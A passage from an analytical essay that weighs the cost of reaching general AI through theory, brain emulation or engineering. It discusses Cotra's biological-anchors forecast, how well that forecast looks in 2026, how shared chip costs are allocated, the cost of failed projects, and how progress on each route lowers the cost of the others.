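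One of his examples shows how differently brains and computers can use computation. Neurons are slow, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things at once. Similarly, somebody who had to run a spreadsheet on a computer that took only 100 steps a second might need a billion processors working in parallel. But spreadsheets don't require that much computation, because an ordinary chip gets the same result with far fewer operations by doing them quickly one after another.

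Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, defended Cotra's method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* as a way to set limits on when AI will arrive. He argued that developers will probably take the cheapest path they can find. If training a huge network would work and somebody can afford it by 2052, AI of this kind should therefore arrive by about that date, whether through the huge network or something better. Karnofsky also rejected the comparison with watts. AI systems had improved steadily as developers used more computation, and had begun to see and to recognise speech as their computation came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. If power use had shown the same pattern, and nobody had a better measure, he would have been interested in forecasts based on watts too.

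Yudkowsky had already objected that an upper limit is worthless if the method wouldn't work at any size. He suspected that networks like GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Current models are far better than that, which counts against his suspicion, though developers have also added new kinds of training. The evolutionary limit has other weaknesses. Cotra's $10^{41}$ FLOP covers only the animals' brains and leaves out the computation needed to simulate their environment. And if human intelligence took a great deal of luck to evolve, as Shulman and Bostrom warn it might have, repeating evolution's search once would probably fail.

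Karnofsky has the stronger argument that the numbers are meaningful, but only for limits that rest on a method people have good reason to think would work. Yudkowsky's objection still rules out estimating the effort one route would take from the effort another would take. It therefore weakens the argument that a theory would take little effort more than it weakens Cotra's forecast, which compares amounts of a single kind of resource.

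### How the forecast looks in 2026

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander finds that Cotra predicted the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices quite well, but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected the computation available for training, adjusted for better methods, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It has grown about 10.7-fold a year, because each year developers used 3.6 times as much computation and made it three times as effective. After six years, the higher rate gives a total about 700 times as large as the lower rate would.

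GPT-3's training took about $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP in 2020, and Cotra's medium-horizon hypothesis requires $10^{11}$ times as much. By a rough calculation, that increase takes about 20 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, but only 11 at 10.7-fold. In 2023 Tom Davidson updated Cotra's model and got a median of 2043. John Crox put newer data into Davidson's version in 2025 and got 2030. Other forecasters have also moved towards earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo has moved his forecast for an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

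The anchors are still untested, since they describe what training would take with the methods of 2020. If methods have improved threefold a year, Grok 4's $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP was equivalent to about $10^{29}$ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is above the median for the lifetime hypothesis and below the medians for all the others. Grok 4 isn't transformative, which is mild evidence against the lifetime hypothesis, but Cotra had given that hypothesis only 5% anyway. Alexander adds that removing every anchor except the medium horizon would barely change Cotra's forecast, because the high and low ones cancel out. The evolution and lifetime anchors therefore affected the forecast less than the name "biological anchors" suggests.

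Cotra's largest error was about knowledge, which Yudkowsky had singled out as hard to measure. Researchers can now estimate its growth, but their estimates differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly three- or fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) argues for 16- to 60-fold a year when developers are matching a level that others have already reached. Over five years, threefold progress compounds to a factor of about 240, and 60-fold progress to nearly 800 million. A forecast that depends on this rate can't be very precise, even for engineering, which has by far the best data of the three routes.

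### Who pays for the chips?

Every route uses computer chips. Neuroscientists need them to trace neurons and simulate brains, and theorists needed them to test Monte Carlo AIXI. Gamers and phone buyers paid for much of the technology. There is no uniquely correct way to divide this shared cost among the routes, and the method chosen can determine whether one route looks "far cheaper" than another.

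Suppose two projects both depend on a $20 billion chip fab, and their other costs are $1 billion and $5 billion. The first project costs $4 billion less whether or not the fab is counted. That makes it 80% cheaper if the fab is excluded, but only 16% cheaper if each project bears the fab's full cost, because the totals are then $21 billion and $25 billion.

A funder deciding what to support next should count only the money that the decision would save or spend. This excludes existing fabs, because choosing theory wouldn't recover the money spent on them. The cost of engineering should include new fabs and data centres built mainly for AI, but only in proportion to their use for research. This rule helps the theory-first route, because theorists can use today's chips without paying for the decades of development behind them. But it doesn't justify comparing the cost of a few theorists with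 the chip industry's entire investment, most of which would have happened anyway.

### Paying for the failures

The spending on neuroscience and engineering includes many failures. It includes the €607 million for the Human Brain Project, which never produced its simulated brain, and OpenAI's computing bills for models it never released. AIXI's cost includes only the time of the people who worked on it. Other people also developed theories of intelligence that led nowhere, but most left no record of what they spent.

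Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992. Its organisers expected computers designed for logical inference to lead to intelligent machines. The government spent about $400 million, and the project trained many researchers but fell far short of its aims. It isn't a pure example of a theory-led project, because it also involved a lot of engineering, but it shows that a project that starts from an elegant idea about reasoning can still be expensive.

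Once failures are counted, the expected cost of a success is the cost of each attempt divided by its chance of success. If a theory costs $5 million to develop and one in a hundred leads to a working design, the expected cost of a design is $500 million. If only one in 100,000 does, it is $500 billion, more than anyone's estimate for emulating a brain. Nobody knows the real chance, because no theory of general intelligence has yet led to an efficient general design. AIXI doesn't count as a success here because it provides only a definition.

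### Routes that lower each other's costs

The routes also depend on one another. A theorist with the right design in 1948 would have had to run it on a machine that performed about 1,000 instructions a second. Reproducing one second of a brain's work, at $10^{15}$ operations, would have taken more than 30,000 years. A good theory takes far less time to run today because other people spent 80 years making computers faster.

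Theorists may need those computers to make the discovery as well. Legg's result on prediction suggests that the search for very general methods has to become experimental at some point, and AI companies use most of their research computing for experiments on learning systems. A theory-first project that went far enough might therefore start to cost about as much as an engineering project.

Progress on one route can also lower the cost of another. If Google's tracing software removes most of the proofreading from a mouse brain map, AI engineers will have saved neuroscientists billions of dollars. Engineers in turn took the layout of convolutional networks from experiments on cats. And if language models can now prove theorems, as OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has done, they could make theory cheaper too. Somebody who found an efficient design with such a model's help might spend very little, but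 only because engineers had already spent billions on the model. So no route has a fixed cost, because the cost of each depends on how far people have already gone along the others.

### What a fair version could claim

The original argument concluded that theory might be far cheaper than neuroscience. Neither side of that comparison has a known price, so a fair version has to claim less:

1. A few researchers defined general intelligence cheaply, without studying the brain.
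2. The brain shows that some design for general intelligence is cheap to run.
3. Fast chips and a large body of published research already exist, and theorists can use them at little extra cost.
4. So a small theoretical project is cheap to *try*, and nobody has shown that it must fail.

There is a reasonable case for funding some theory. A $20 million programme that could produce an efficient design, saving the AI industry $100 billion, would be worth its price if its chance of success were better than one in 5,000. Anthropic now spends $20 million on computing in less than five hours, so money is hardly an obstacle.

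But the argument gives no reason to think the chance is as high as one in 5,000, and the low price of a theory is no evidence either way. A supporter would have to point to progress on the missing step, such as a method derived from the theory that learns more than engineers' existing methods from the same data and computation. The same test applies to a small project that looks for the brain's learning algorithm, which could also be cheap. Present evidence doesn't show which of the two is the better bet.
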